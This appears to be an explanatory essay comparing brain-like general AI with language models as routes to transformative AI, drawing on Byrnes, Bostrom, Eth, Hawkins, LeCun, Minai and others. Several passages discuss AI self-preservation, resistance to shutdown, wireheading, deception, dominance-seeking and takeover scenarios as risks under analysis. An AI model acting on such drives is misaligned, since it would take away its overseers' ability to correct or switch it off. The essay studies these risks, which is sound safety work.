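# Would brain-like general AI be a safer route to transformative AI than language models?

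## What brain-like AI is and what is being compared

Brain-like AI is artificial intelligence that uses the main learning and decision principles of the human brain, without copying any particular person's brain. Nobody has yet built a generally capable version. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether it would be a safer alternative to the language models behind today's chatbots and AI agents. Some expect it to be easier to understand, more human in its motives or slower to arrive. Others think it is the most dangerous kind of AI anyone could build.

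The argument concerns general AI, or AGI, which can work out and carry through almost any intellectual task that a human can, including tasks that are new to it. Researchers define it differently. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who works on brain-inspired algorithms, describes the aim in a University of Rochester interview as systems that understand, reason and learn as humans do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives an example task instead of a threshold in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). The AI would write a business plan, found the company and grow it over some years to a billion dollars of yearly revenue, without human intervention. People manage such things without help from a more intelligent species, and he expects the same of a general AI.

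Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it can do everything a person can. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans in nearly every field.

### Three things to copy

Every route in the debate copies something from humans. A language model copies human text. Brain-like AI copies the brain's algorithms, the rules by which a brain learns and decides. It counts as brain-like even if engineers reinvent those rules without studying a brain. Whole brain emulation copies one person's brain in a detailed simulation that should think and remember as that person does.

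A lobster's stomach illustrates the difference between copying a brain's algorithms and copying the brain itself. A cluster of some thirty neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, keeps the stomach moving by producing a simple rhythm. Biologists have its wiring diagram and decades of recordings, but according to the science historian Matthew Cobb they still cannot fully explain how it works. Byrnes (2020), in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, points out that a programmer can write a rhythm in one line of code without copying the neurons. He thinks the same holds for the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, where people can find out what useful thing a circuit does and write code to do it. He was less sure about the brainstem and the hypothalamus, the deep structures behind instinct, since an instinct may have evolved because it helped in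 500 kinds of situation and hurt in 499, with no simple principle to explain it.

An emulation of a person has to preserve whatever makes them that person, so it cannot take the programmer's shortcut. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes doubted that a scan of every neuron and synapse (a junction between neurons) would be enough.

"Brain-inspired" also covers neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's electrical signalling, mostly to save power. Li Guoqi's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has gone further and trained large models built from units that behave more like living neurons. The models have 7 and 76 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* (赵, 2026) describes the project. Although their units are closer to biology, these are still language models whose skill comes from text. "Neuromorphic" also has a second meaning, because the philosopher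 Nick Bostrom and the researcher Daniel Eth used "neuromorphic AI" for brain-like AI in the full sense, with no special chips implied.

Almost all modern AI already shares something with the brain, if only the use of large networks that learn. Some systems also learn from reward, and some plan ahead. But engineers have not reproduced the way a human thought such as "I'm going to the shop" combines an immediate action with predictions and a flexible plan within one model of the world.

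### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a network of random numbers. Engineers feed it a huge amount of human text, and at each step the network predicts the next word or word fragment. A procedure called backpropagation works out how much each number contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network continues a text much as a person would. This is called imitation learning, which means learning to produce what a human would have produced in the same situation. Training compute, the usual measure of the size of a training effort, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

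Next, developers train the network by reward. It answers questions or carries out tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more common. The developers then release the model, and its numbers stay fixed. The model can still use whatever is in its current input, such as a long document or notes from an earlier session, but the network is unchanged once that input is removed.

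Byrnes holds that the abilities of language models come overwhelmingly from imitation. He thinks this kind of imitation is stranger than it looks, and calls it "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A boy who copies his father's way of hammering does so because he wants to hammer, or wants to be like his father. A language model in its first stage of training has no such motive, and training on text simply makes it disposed to produce similar text.

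### A brain in two parts

Byrnes's account of the brain is the most detailed picture in this debate of what a brain-like AI would contain. He divides the brain into two subsystems. One of them, the learning subsystem, takes up more than 90 per cent of the volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum and the cerebellum. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), he argues that these parts start out with outputs no better than chance and become useful only by learning within a lifetime. He does not mean that they are blank slates, because the genome supplies learning rules and large-scale wiring, much as an engineer does for an artificial network, but not the content.

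The steering subsystem is the remaining tenth or less of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and it works from birth. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2026) compares its circuits to the detailed, special-purpose rules in tax software. For example, one rule raises goosebumps when the body is cold, and another starts rewarding the cortex for getting food when the body is underfed. The steering subsystem also has its own senses. A mouse's brainstem contains a detector for incoming birds, wired directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes explains that the visual cortex could not do this job because the genome cannot fix in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent a dark shape growing overhead.

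The steering subsystem's important output for AI is reward. A reward function scores a learning system's current situation as good or bad, and Byrnes places the brain's reward function in these old, mostly inborn circuits. He argues that a squirrel's cortex and a human's are similar learning machines, and that squirrels bury nuts while humans chase social status largely because different signals trained their cortices.

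Suppose a two-year-old encounters a hot stove. Her cortex hasn't yet learned that stoves are dangerous, and curiosity, an inborn drive, leads her to touch the glowing ring. It hurts, a reflex pulls her hand away, and her steering subsystem sends a strongly negative signal. Learning circuits then adjust so that whatever her cortex was representing just before (the ring, the reaching) comes to predict that signal. Byrnes calls these circuits thought assessors and suspects that most of them are in the striatum. When she thinks of touching the ring again the next morning, the assessors predict pain, the steering subsystem marks the idea as bad, and the cortex replaces it with another before she acts.

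The assessors connect the inborn steering subsystem to concepts that a person has learned. There are perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, each trained to predict one inborn signal. They are needed because the steering subsystem has no built-in representation of a stove, debt or professional disgrace, yet people find debt and disgrace highly motivating. An essay in the magazine Asterisk on Byrnes's work gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires. No inborn circuit can recognise an admired colleague, so her reaction has to depend on what she has learned.

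When the same child later wants a biscuit from a hot tray, she will fetch the oven glove first. Before she moves, she runs the plan through a world model, her learned expectations about what leads to what. Computer scientists call this combination of reward learning and planning model-based reinforcement learning. The child also has no separate training phase. Lasting learning while a system is in use is called continual learning, and in Byrnes's account the brain does it all the time.

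A language model can also warn against touching a hot stove, because many people have written that warning down. Its advice doesn't come from having felt pain, and accidents after its release won't change its network. The child needed only one burn to learn the same lesson. Sample efficiency is how little data a system needs to reach a given level of skill, and people do strikingly well on this measure.

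An engineer building a system on this plan would have to supply a counterpart to the brain's steering subsystem. That counterpart need not resemble the human one, which is why people disagree about whether brain-like AI would have human motives.

### What neuroscientists dispute

Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists agree with him. He thinks the modeller Randall O'Reilly probably does, but that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, do not, because they hold that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. Other researchers use the term "evolutionary pretraining" to mean that the cortex is partly competent before it has learned anything. This disagreement matters for AI because, if the cortex holds much inborn content, copying its general learning rules will achieve less than Byrnes expects, and some of what makes people human may lie outside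 the steering subsystem.

Studies of newborns should be able to settle the question, but so far they have not. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over a newborn's eye, face, head and limb movements, and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond, as Byrnes's position requires. But researchers have disagreed for decades even about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, and a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

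Cell biology offers less direct support. An essay in Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This pattern would be expected if those regions contain evolved, special-purpose rules and the cortex repeats a generic design. However, the finding does not show that the cortex starts out empty. The essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls his theory "far from validated in its details".

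Byrnes holds that the brain's two subsystems are both at least half a billion years old and evolved together. He admits that this division resembles the "triune brain", a theory of the 1960s and 1970s in which newer layers were stacked on top of a reptilian brain, but he calls that theory rubbish. Biologists have abandoned it because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all its layers.

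Another doubt is about how much computation happens inside a single neuron. Xu Ninglong's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained mice to work out a hidden rule about sounds, changed the rule without warning, and watched individual neurons in the auditory cortex as the animals adapted. The Chinese news site 科学网 reported in *人脑为何比AI更灵活？* (2026) that a neuron's far branches carried the inferred rule, its cell body carried the incoming sound, and the neuron compared the two. The team concludes that flexible inference happens inside neurons in real time, while changes in the connections between neurons preserve what has already proved reliable. This is compatible with Byrnes's two subsystems, because he leaves open which physical parts of the brain store what it learns. It is a bigger problem for engineers who hope to copy the cortex as a network of simple units with adjustable connections.

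The brain also uses neuromodulators, slow chemical signals that retune whole regions within seconds or minutes. "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network," the neurobiologist Mac Shine says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Byrnes would presumably use the lobster example to argue that researchers can find out what the chemistry achieves and ignore how it works. That may be right for the cortex, but nobody will know until someone tries it at scale.

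### Where the two routes stand

In December 2026, language models are much further along than brain-like AI. Language models working as agents, which act on a computer over many steps, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that build them. These achievements are hard to reconcile with Byrnes's statement in January that such models cannot really figure things out beyond what humans already know. They are less relevant to his example of the company, where success depends on years of learning things that nobody has written down.

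No brain-like general AI exists. Existing work is small in scale, and neither of the two research projects described here comes near general AI. A team from Graz University of Technology and Italy's National Research Council has built a planning system modelled on the hippocampus. The system sketches many possible routes to a goal, keeps evaluating them as it goes, and can adapt to a changed situation without retraining. Its tests were finding a path across a plane, orienting itself in an abstract space with more dimensions, and assembling and taking apart block structures (刘, 2026, *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法*). The team describes the work as early and does not mean it to replace language models. At MIT, neuroscientists have shown that randomly connected units, given simple rules for when connections should change, can reshape themselves into a network that learns (Michalowski, 2026, *How artificial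 neural networks build their own learning machinery*).

Language models might also acquire some of the brain's features, and continual learning is the one most often discussed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the problem was less difficult than it seems. The newsletter Interconnects argues that no new kind of learning is needed, because a model with better access to the right records will come to use them in a way that feels like rapid adaptation. If Amodei or Interconnects is right, the resulting system would share one more trait with the brain but would still have learned first from human text, so arguments about brain-like AI would not automatically apply to it.

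### Three questions

People who like the idea of brain-like AI tend to conflate the claim that it is likely with the claim that it would make for a better future than other kinds of AI. Byrnes objected to this in his 2020 post, writing that the two questions are unrelated. He had grown sympathetic to the view that brain-like AI is likely, but he was undecided about whether it would be better. He thought the second question was urgent because decisions about what to research depend on it.

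Whether brain-like AI is likely depends on neuroscience, engineering, and how far language models get in the meantime. Byrnes forecasts a superintelligent version in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it might take more or less time. Whether it would be safer depends on the finished system and the people who control it. Whether hastening it would lower the total risk from AI is a separate policy question. Someone could think brain-like AI is the safer kind and still oppose a crash programme to build it, because the language-model companies would continue anyway and the world would then have to deal with both. Byrnes works on making brain-like AI safe, and he wishes everyone would stop trying to figure out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until safety research is much further along.

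Timing complicates the policy question. Takeoff, the transition from AI of modest importance to superintelligence, may be slow or fast. A new algorithm could make it fast if it ran immediately on chips that companies had already installed for other purposes, which are called a hardware overhang. Differential technology development is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive. Anyone who uses this strategy to argue for hastening brain-like AI has to show that doing so would change which kind of AI comes first. If it only made transformative AI arrive sooner, there would be less time to prepare for either kind.

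## The case that brain-like AI would be safer

Safety researchers usually warn against expecting an AI to behave like a person. One standard reason is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence and its goals are largely independent, so a highly intelligent machine might want only to make paperclips. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) accept the warning for other kinds of AI but reject it for brain-like AI. They argue that if engineers reproduce the essential computations of human thought, what psychologists know about people is evidence about how the machine will behave. If the machine became secretive, for example, its developers could consider why people become secretive, and the same explanation might well apply.

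### Social drives

David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and the brain modeller Randall O'Reilly also suspect that a brain-like AI would need some human drives to become intelligent at all. These drives, such as curiosity and the wish for company, come before concepts. A baby attends to faces and voices long before it knows what a friend is, and much of what it later learns comes from the people it attends to. If a brain-like AI has to learn in the same way, its builders can't remove the sociability and keep the intelligence. Bostrom's thesis would then be a poor guide to this kind of machine.

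Their safety proposals follow from this. They would give the AI drives to care for others, to belong and to cooperate, and then bring it up among people who treat it well and set a moral example. They would also copy satiation. A hungry person wants food badly and a well-fed person hardly wants it, and a reward that shrinks in this way gives a machine little reason to turn the planet into paperclips. (Not every human want works like that. People with a billion dollars often want a second.)

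The argument is weak where it moves from intelligence to friendliness. An AI that learns from people needs to be interested in them, but a con artist is interested in people without wishing them well. Even if learning requires some social drives, kindness might not be one of them.

### An answer to the charge of special danger

LessWrong's reference entry *Neuromorphic AI* gives the opposing view, that the builders of a brain-like AI might understand it only well enough to run it. The AI would also lack the advantages of whole brain emulation, which would carry over human values with high fidelity, and of an AI designed from scratch, which might be clean enough for someone to prove things about it.

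On the question of proof, Jilk and his co-authors say that nobody can fully verify any general AI in advance, because the real world is unpredictable and no computation can establish that every action the AI might take is acceptable. A clean design therefore has less of an advantage than it seems to. The builders of a brain-like AI could at least compare its thinking with human thinking, which people have studied for a long time.

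This answer is stronger now than it was in 2017, because the main alternative turned out to be language models, and nobody can prove that they are safe either. But it doesn't address the comparison with emulation. It also shows only that the other routes lack guarantees, and two systems without guarantees can still differ greatly in how likely they are to do harm.

### How goals change

In a later chapter, *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, the same four researchers, Herd, Read and colleagues, look more closely at human motivation. They start from the fact that people change what they want, which should worry anyone who wants human-like machines. People learn to like mushrooms, switch political sides, and take up drugs and give them up. This happens because whatever predicts a reward tends to become rewarding in itself, which is how people come to care about money or stamps. The obvious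 remedy is to write an AI's goals into its code and prevent it from acquiring new ones.

However, the meaning of the AI's goals may change as it keeps learning about the world. Suppose engineers tell it to make diamonds and define a diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. When the AI learns about quarks, it may no longer apply the definition as they intended. Happiness is much harder to define than a diamond. An AI with the goal of making people happy might start with conventional methods and later decide that forcing heroin on them would work better.

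People cope with this problem fairly well. A Christian who loses her faith may still believe that she should help the poor, because helping them has come to matter to her for its own sake. The same looseness that lets human goals drift also protects them when beliefs change. Herd and his co-authors infer that modeling an AI's motivation on that of humans would be "both easier and safer" than writing its goals by hand. They add that most humans are arguably benevolent enough that, given nearly unlimited power, they would probably make other people much better off and prevent disasters such as nuclear war.

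They then raise a serious difficulty for their own proposal. A human-like AI that could edit itself might turn up its own reward, which researchers call wireheading. They ask the reader to imagine an implant that produces lasting ecstasy, pauses long enough for its owner to eat, and has none of the usual drawbacks of a drug. Someone who judges the offer by their present goals will refuse it, because those goals would go unmet, while someone who adds up future pleasure will accept. An AI that accepted could be dangerous as well as useless, because it would want to keep running for as long as possible and humans might switch it off.

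Engineers could try to make the AI judge every plan by its current motives, as the first person does. But predicting the full outcome of every passing thought would take enormous computing power, and people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. The chapter suggests a compromise in which the AI uses quick learned estimates to guide its thoughts but fully evaluates its actions. According to the chapter, this might work in principle but might be too difficult in practice, and measures against one kind of goal change tend to make another kind worse.

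### A co-author's second thoughts

One of the four no longer endorses the 2017 paper's "rather optimistic conclusions", though he still endorses much of its logic (*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, 2025). He says he only half endorsed the conclusions at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors.

He gives two reasons in the discussion below the post. The first is that a brain-like AI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. He cites Byrnes's "extensive and lonely attempt" to do so. He thinks humans have elaborate inborn machinery for creating and preserving kindness, which is weak or missing in the 5 to 10 per cent of people whom others consider sociopathic or psychopathic, and in every AI yet built or conceived. He thinks training an AI to act well or to understand ethics would not make up for the lack.

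His second reason is that even an AI with the right instincts would be outside the society that helps keep people decent. He points out that humans often behave terribly even within it. Slavery and genocide depended partly on people with normal instincts. Some talked themselves into false beliefs about the victims, while others knew better but went along to protect their families.

The first reason doesn't rule out the 2017 proposal as a research programme, since someone might still work out how the instincts operate. The second is harder to answer, and it counts directly against the guess that most people would use nearly unlimited power well. Very few people have ever held anything close to such power, and the record of absolute rulers isn't encouraging.

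In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and if humans can't, the future is lost whatever anyone builds. This is a good reason to study social drives, but it doesn't show how likely a company is to build an AI that is human-like enough.

### A shared machine

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit founded in 2015, wants to build a general AI by writing a machine-learning module for each part of the brain and connecting the modules roughly as the brain connects its parts. Its chairman, Hiroshi Yamakawa, explained why in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Full Transcript* (2017). He expects it to be easier to give such an AI human behaviour and a human sense of values, and comparatively easy to talk to it even if it became much more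 intelligent than people. His example is an AI that looks after children and has to understand how they feel.

Yamakawa also argues that no company could easily make brain-like AI its own, because developers everywhere can work from the same plan as neuroscientists reveal more of the brain's structure. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) describes how specialists pair a map of the brain's connections with a diagram of what each part might compute. A programmer who knows little neuroscience can then build a part from the diagram.

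It isn't clear that the first advantage follows from this method. A wiring plan shows which brain regions exchange signals, but an engineer also needs to know what the brain rewards. According to Byrnes, human motives come from those rewards. In a 2021 paper, Yamakawa justifies copying the brain mainly as a way to narrow the search for general AI and so reach it faster.

The ownership argument conflicts with a fear Yamakawa expresses in the same interview. He thinks the greatest danger comes from a growing number of decision-makers who can each destroy humanity, and he compares them to people with bombs in a small room. Developing general AI openly might well increase the number of such decision-makers.

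His later statements are more guarded. Yamakawa, Taniguchi and Nakashima (2025), in *Invitation to Submit*, asked researchers for work on making brain-inspired AI interpretable, ethical and safe, which suggests that the architecture does not guarantee those qualities. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he now argues that superintelligence will be difficult to control fully and could betray humans, and that a mutually beneficial relationship with AIs is the most promising path.

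### Familiar minds

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, expects less than the other advocates. He doesn't think anyone can make a general AI perfectly safe, so he proposes a lower standard, bounded alignment, which an AI meets if almost everyone it affects finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time. People already accept this standard for well-behaved humans and trained animals.

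He thinks higher standards can't be met because an AI needs dangerous qualities to be useful. A robot attendant in a nursing home would have to act without constant instruction, imagine what might go wrong and keep learning while it worked there. A robot with these abilities can also deceive and disobey, and as it learns, it may lose the good behaviour it had when it left the factory.

Minai argues that people would have a better chance of understanding and training brain-like AI. People understand why a bird flies away or a bee stings someone who swats at it, because they also run from danger and fight back when attacked. They couldn't draw on shared instincts like these to understand an AI that had nothing in common with animals. He therefore wants engineers to make AI more like an animal in its architecture, its drives and its way of representing the world, perhaps with built-in traits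 that make it easier to train or that expose bad behaviour early.

Minai would also teach a brain-like AI values from the start, in stages, as people teach children. Developers of language models correct behaviour only after the main training, which he compares to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves.

But Minai thinks any general intelligence needs a drive for self-preservation, which he says leads to others such as dominance-seeking, and these are among the drives safety researchers fear most. He can reply that people have long experience with ambitious and frightened creatures but none with truly alien ones. He doesn't claim much more than that, and he expects even deeply taught values to fail sometimes under stress or bad influence, as they do in humans.

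### Leaving the drives out

Jeff Hawkins, a technologist who founded the brain-research company Numenta, thinks that brain-like AI would be safe for the opposite reason. He wants engineers to copy the neocortex and leave out the older parts of the brain. The neocortex builds models of everything from the feel of a coffee cup to the meaning of a traffic signal. Hunger, lust and the fear of death come from the older parts. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog account of his debate with the writer Sam Harris, Hawkins concedes that AI carries risks but denies that they are existential, because machines will have only the brain that people give them.

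A model of the world, like a map, has no goals. Hawkins holds that machines will have human-like emotions and drives only if people deliberately build them in. His book *A Thousand Brains* has one chapter on the existential risks of machine intelligence and another on those of human intelligence.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others object that a machine with no goals would be of little use, so people will give it some, and almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to stay in existence and acquire resources. Even without an inborn fear of death, a machine could resist being switched off if it can work out that it will achieve nothing afterwards. Hawkins's argument gives us reason to doubt that a machine would be jealous or vengeful, but much less reason to doubt that it could be dangerous because it pursues its goals effectively.

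Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, sketched a goal-driven system in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the sequence with the best score. Engineers write part of the scoring system, and the AI cannot change that part by learning. Another part learns to predict the scores the first will give, much like Byrnes's thought assessors. LeCun has argued that people could control such an AI by building in objectives that act as guardrails, because every plan it makes would have to satisfy them. He contrasts this with a language model, which produces one word after another and which a clever prompt can get to behave in ways it was trained to avoid.

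This would be an advantage if engineers could write the guardrails correctly, but they would face the problem of the diamonds and the quarks. A rule against harming people constrains a plan only if the system's learned idea of harm matches what the engineers meant and keeps matching it as the system learns.

These proposals call for incompatible designs. Jilk and his co-authors would fill what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem with human social drives, Hawkins would leave most of that subsystem out, and LeCun would have engineers write its contents. Evidence for one proposal can therefore be evidence against another. If an AI needs social drives in order to learn, as the 2017 paper suggests, then Hawkins's bare cortex won't become very intelligent. If it can become intelligent without them, a company in a hurry may leave them out. The argument that brain-like AI will be safe because it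 shares our social drives is also incompatible with the argument that it will be safe because it lacks them.

### Copying selectively

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) presents the most cautious version of the case. It reviews eight ways in which neuroscience might help. Some would make AI more brain-like, for example by inferring what the brain rewards or by simulating the brain in biological detail. Others would improve existing systems by training them further on brain recordings or by examining them with neuroscientists' methods. Several of the proposals would be just as useful to a company that builds only language models, although Minai cites the review as support for making AI more brain-like.

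The authors don't regard humans as safe. They mention war, prejudice and how easily people are manipulated, and they warn that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these weaknesses along with its strengths. They would rather copy only particular good properties, such as the ability to cooperate and to work out what others are thinking.

Robust perception is the proponents' clearest example of a brain ability that could make AI safer. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, one author shows a photograph of his dog that an AI correctly labels as a chihuahua. After he adds noise too faint for a person to notice, the AI confidently labels the dog as a microwave. More data and computing power have not fixed this weakness, but human vision copes with such noise easily. Engineers could copy whatever makes human vision robust without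 copying human ambition. The author admits, though, that neuroscientists don't yet know what makes it robust, and that they understand many other safety-relevant abilities just as poorly.

### From safer to sooner

Human-like motives could be a reason to build brain-like AI quickly, because a well-meaning superintelligence that arrived first might restrain a worse one. Herd and his co-authors come close to making this argument when they call hand-written goals "impractically slow relative to other approaches". But they recommend a design without asking anyone to build it sooner.

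The co-author who changed his mind does weakly favour speeding up the development of human-like assistants built on language models. He hopes that these assistants will alarm the public with their strange mistakes while they are still too weak to take over, but he admits that this might also speed up dangerous progress.

If brain-like AI would belong to everyone, that is a reason to finish it before a company finishes a privately owned rival. Yamakawa comes closest to drawing this conclusion. He describes the merits of quick development at length, and in 2017 his organisation's official goal was general AI by around 2030. But the quick development he wants would not give us more time afterwards, since he expected AI to go from matching one human to matching all of humanity combined in perhaps a few days or months.

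Hawkins's argument removes a reason for delay, because if machines without drives pose no existential risk, people may as well have the benefits early. He wants AI researchers to turn to the neocortex, but Shortform, summarizing his ideas, presents this as the way to achieve general AI and doesn't suggest that it would forestall a more dangerous kind. LeCun has likewise urged researchers to move away from language models mainly because he thinks they won't reach human-level intelligence. Minai could argue that people should deploy familiar minds before alien ones, but he doesn't call for speed. He concludes that people must accept the risk or hope that true general AI never arrives.

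Mineault and colleagues prefer work that improves safety without drastically raising capability, and the article in The Transmitter calls for large-scale neuroscience now. The Devcon talk *NeuroAI for AI safety* connects the field to "d/acc", a programme for speeding up defensive technologies that resembles differential technology development. These researchers want to speed up our understanding of the brain, but large brain-mapping projects would probably reveal more about the learning algorithms that Byrnes wants left alone, as well as about the drives he studies.

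## The case that brain-like AI would be the most dangerous route

The fear that brain research might produce the wrong kind of machine grew out of an older argument for whole brain emulation: if nobody can work out how to give an AI good goals, it might be safer to copy a good person. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) took this idea seriously but ended up doubtful, partly because of what he thought the research would produce along the way.

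### Three hopes for emulation

Bostrom considers three advantages that an emulation might have over other AI. People might understand its abilities better, it might inherit human motives, and it might lead to a slower takeoff.

He finds it plausible that people would understand an emulation better, but only until someone modifies it. We have long experience of what human minds do well and badly, but none of what happens when engineers rework such a mind to make it cleverer. A program that careful engineers designed to be understandable might be easier to predict as it undergoes similar changes.

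Whether human motives survive depends on the quality of the copy. An online reading group noted in *Superintelligence 27* (2015) that preserving someone's values might take a more faithful copy than doing profitable work would. A company could then have a product to sell before it had the person it meant to copy. Even a perfect copy would be only as good as a human, and Bostrom points out that humans can be selfish and cruel. Nobody can be sure how a virtuous person would behave with superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world. He does grant that an emulation is more likely to want human sorts of things than to want paperclips. (One member of the reading group suggested elephants as a gentler template, since they don't hunt or make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.)

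Bostrom sees some reasons to expect a slower takeoff from brain emulation but doesn't find them decisive. An emulation would use computing power inefficiently, so it might have less of a hardware overhang to exploit. Extra hardware might also only let emulations run faster or in greater numbers, whereas another kind of AI could use all the available chips to run one larger mind. A slower takeoff would give people more time to react, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which he doubts is desirable.

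Emulation would also be followed by a second dangerous step. Bostrom thinks AI free of the brain's constraints is ultimately more powerful, so people would still face its arrival later. Let p₁ be the chance that emulation ends in catastrophe, and p₂ the chance that the later AI does, given that humanity survived the emulations. The total risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. With made-up figures of 10 per cent for p₁ and 20 per cent for p₂, the total is 28 per cent, and starting with emulation would be safer only if going straight to AI carried a higher risk.

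Building AI directly might be riskier than building brain emulations first, because emulations could help with the second step, the move from emulations to AI. If they ran 100,000 times faster than a brain, a six-month lead over competitors would give them 50,000 subjective years to think about how to make AI safe. But Bostrom concludes that building emulations first looks attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about how biological humans would manage the arrival of AI.

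### What a partial copy loses

All this assumes that a project to emulate the brain will produce an emulation. It might instead produce what Bostrom calls neuromorphic AI, which imitates some of the cortex's organisation without reproducing a mind. He suggests calling a machine an emulation only if it reproduces the values and habits of thought of a particular person or a typical human being.

A machine that only partly copies the brain could lose even the limited benefits that Bostrom allows an emulation. It might not share the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so experience with people would be a poor guide to its abilities. Its builders might not understand it either. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom compares them to a student who gets good marks by copying a classmate's exam answers without learning the subject. The machine also wouldn't have human motives by default.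 Bostrom doesn't discuss whether its takeoff would be slow, but he hoped emulation's would be mainly because simulating biological detail takes so much computing power, and a partial copy leaves out most of that detail.

Bostrom feared that emulation research would produce such a machine first, because a serious project would collect extensive anatomical data and build better models of cortical circuits long before anyone could copy a whole brain. The data and models might show how the brain holds structured information in working memory, or whether the cortex has a standard processing unit and how it is wired. AI researchers would want to use these findings, as they used earlier research on brains and behaviour to develop the artificial neuron and reinforcement learning.

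He calls this a technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to bring about another. He advises considering what else a technology might lead to before pursuing it. Suppose that emulation is the best outcome, AI designed from scratch the second best and neuromorphic AI the worst. Pursuing emulation might then be worse than pursuing AI designed from scratch, because work on emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead.

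Bostrom suggests in a note that supporters of emulation should fund brain scanning rather than computational models of neurons, since scanning would probably help AI developers less. He adds that extra funding can make emulation arrive before AI only if the two are already close and AI is slightly ahead. Otherwise, the funding may do little except hasten neuromorphic AI. His ranking compares averages, and he accepts that some AI designed from scratch would be less safe than some neuromorphic AI.

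### Mess and compassion

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth 2017) develops this into a three-way ranking. Eth agrees with Bostrom that brain-like AI is the worst kind to get first, but unlike him ranks emulation above AI designed from scratch, because emulated people could work on making the later AI safe.

Eth ranks brain-like AI last because he expects it to be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align with any chosen set of values. He also thinks it would lack the compassion of an emulated person. An emulation might be even messier, but it would come with safeguards, and psychologists and psychiatrists could even screen it for antisocial tendencies.

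He draws the result as a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Safety first falls as designs become more brain-like, because they get messier, and it reaches its lowest point at brain-like AI. Only a very close copy of the brain has human values, which make it safer than a machine designed from scratch.

The curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on data. It also treats similarity to the brain as a single quantity, but engineers could copy the cortex closely and the hypothalamus not at all, or copy both roughly. Jilk and his co-authors want to put human social drives into a machine that is otherwise far from an emulation. If they succeeded, the machine would have compassion without being a close copy of the brain, which would contradict the curve. Hawkins's proposal to copy the neocortex and leave out the drives, however, fits the bottom of the dip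 almost exactly.

Eth hoped to avoid the dip by developing nanoscale probes that could record activity inside living brain cells. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because much of the brain's information processing happens at that scale. This plan has the same weakness as Bostrom's advice about scanning. Eth says the probes would benefit neuroscience, which is one of the two things he thinks brain-like AI mainly requires.

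### Messier than what?

When Bostrom compared brain-like AI with AI designed from scratch, he imagined that programmers of the latter might prove theorems about how their system would behave as it grew more intelligent. Language models aren't designed that way, because training sets the numbers inside the network and nobody chooses what each one does.

Bostrom's article for The Conversation describes an approach that resembles today's leading route to general AI. He calls it brute force, and his example is a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate programs and keeps the best. With enough hardware, such a method could succeed even if its users didn't fully understand what they were building. He considers both brute force and neuromorphic AI undesirable for this reason, and by that test today's leading route has the same fault. Eth's ranking has a similar problem. He treats extensions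 of machine learning as AI designed from scratch, and so credits them with a tidiness they don't have.

Brain-like AI could still be messier than language models if engineers copied biology closely. The neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov told Quanta Magazine that artificial networks are "huge simplifications" and that a real neuron is "this wicked complicated thing". In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes uses a 1996 experiment to show how strange evolved machinery can be. Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit with 37 logic gates, and it did something that seemed impossible with those parts. The circuit didn't use all its transistors as on-off switches, it depended partly on stray electrical effects, and it worked differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. The brain evolved under no more pressure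 to be tidy than that circuit did, and it has billions of components.

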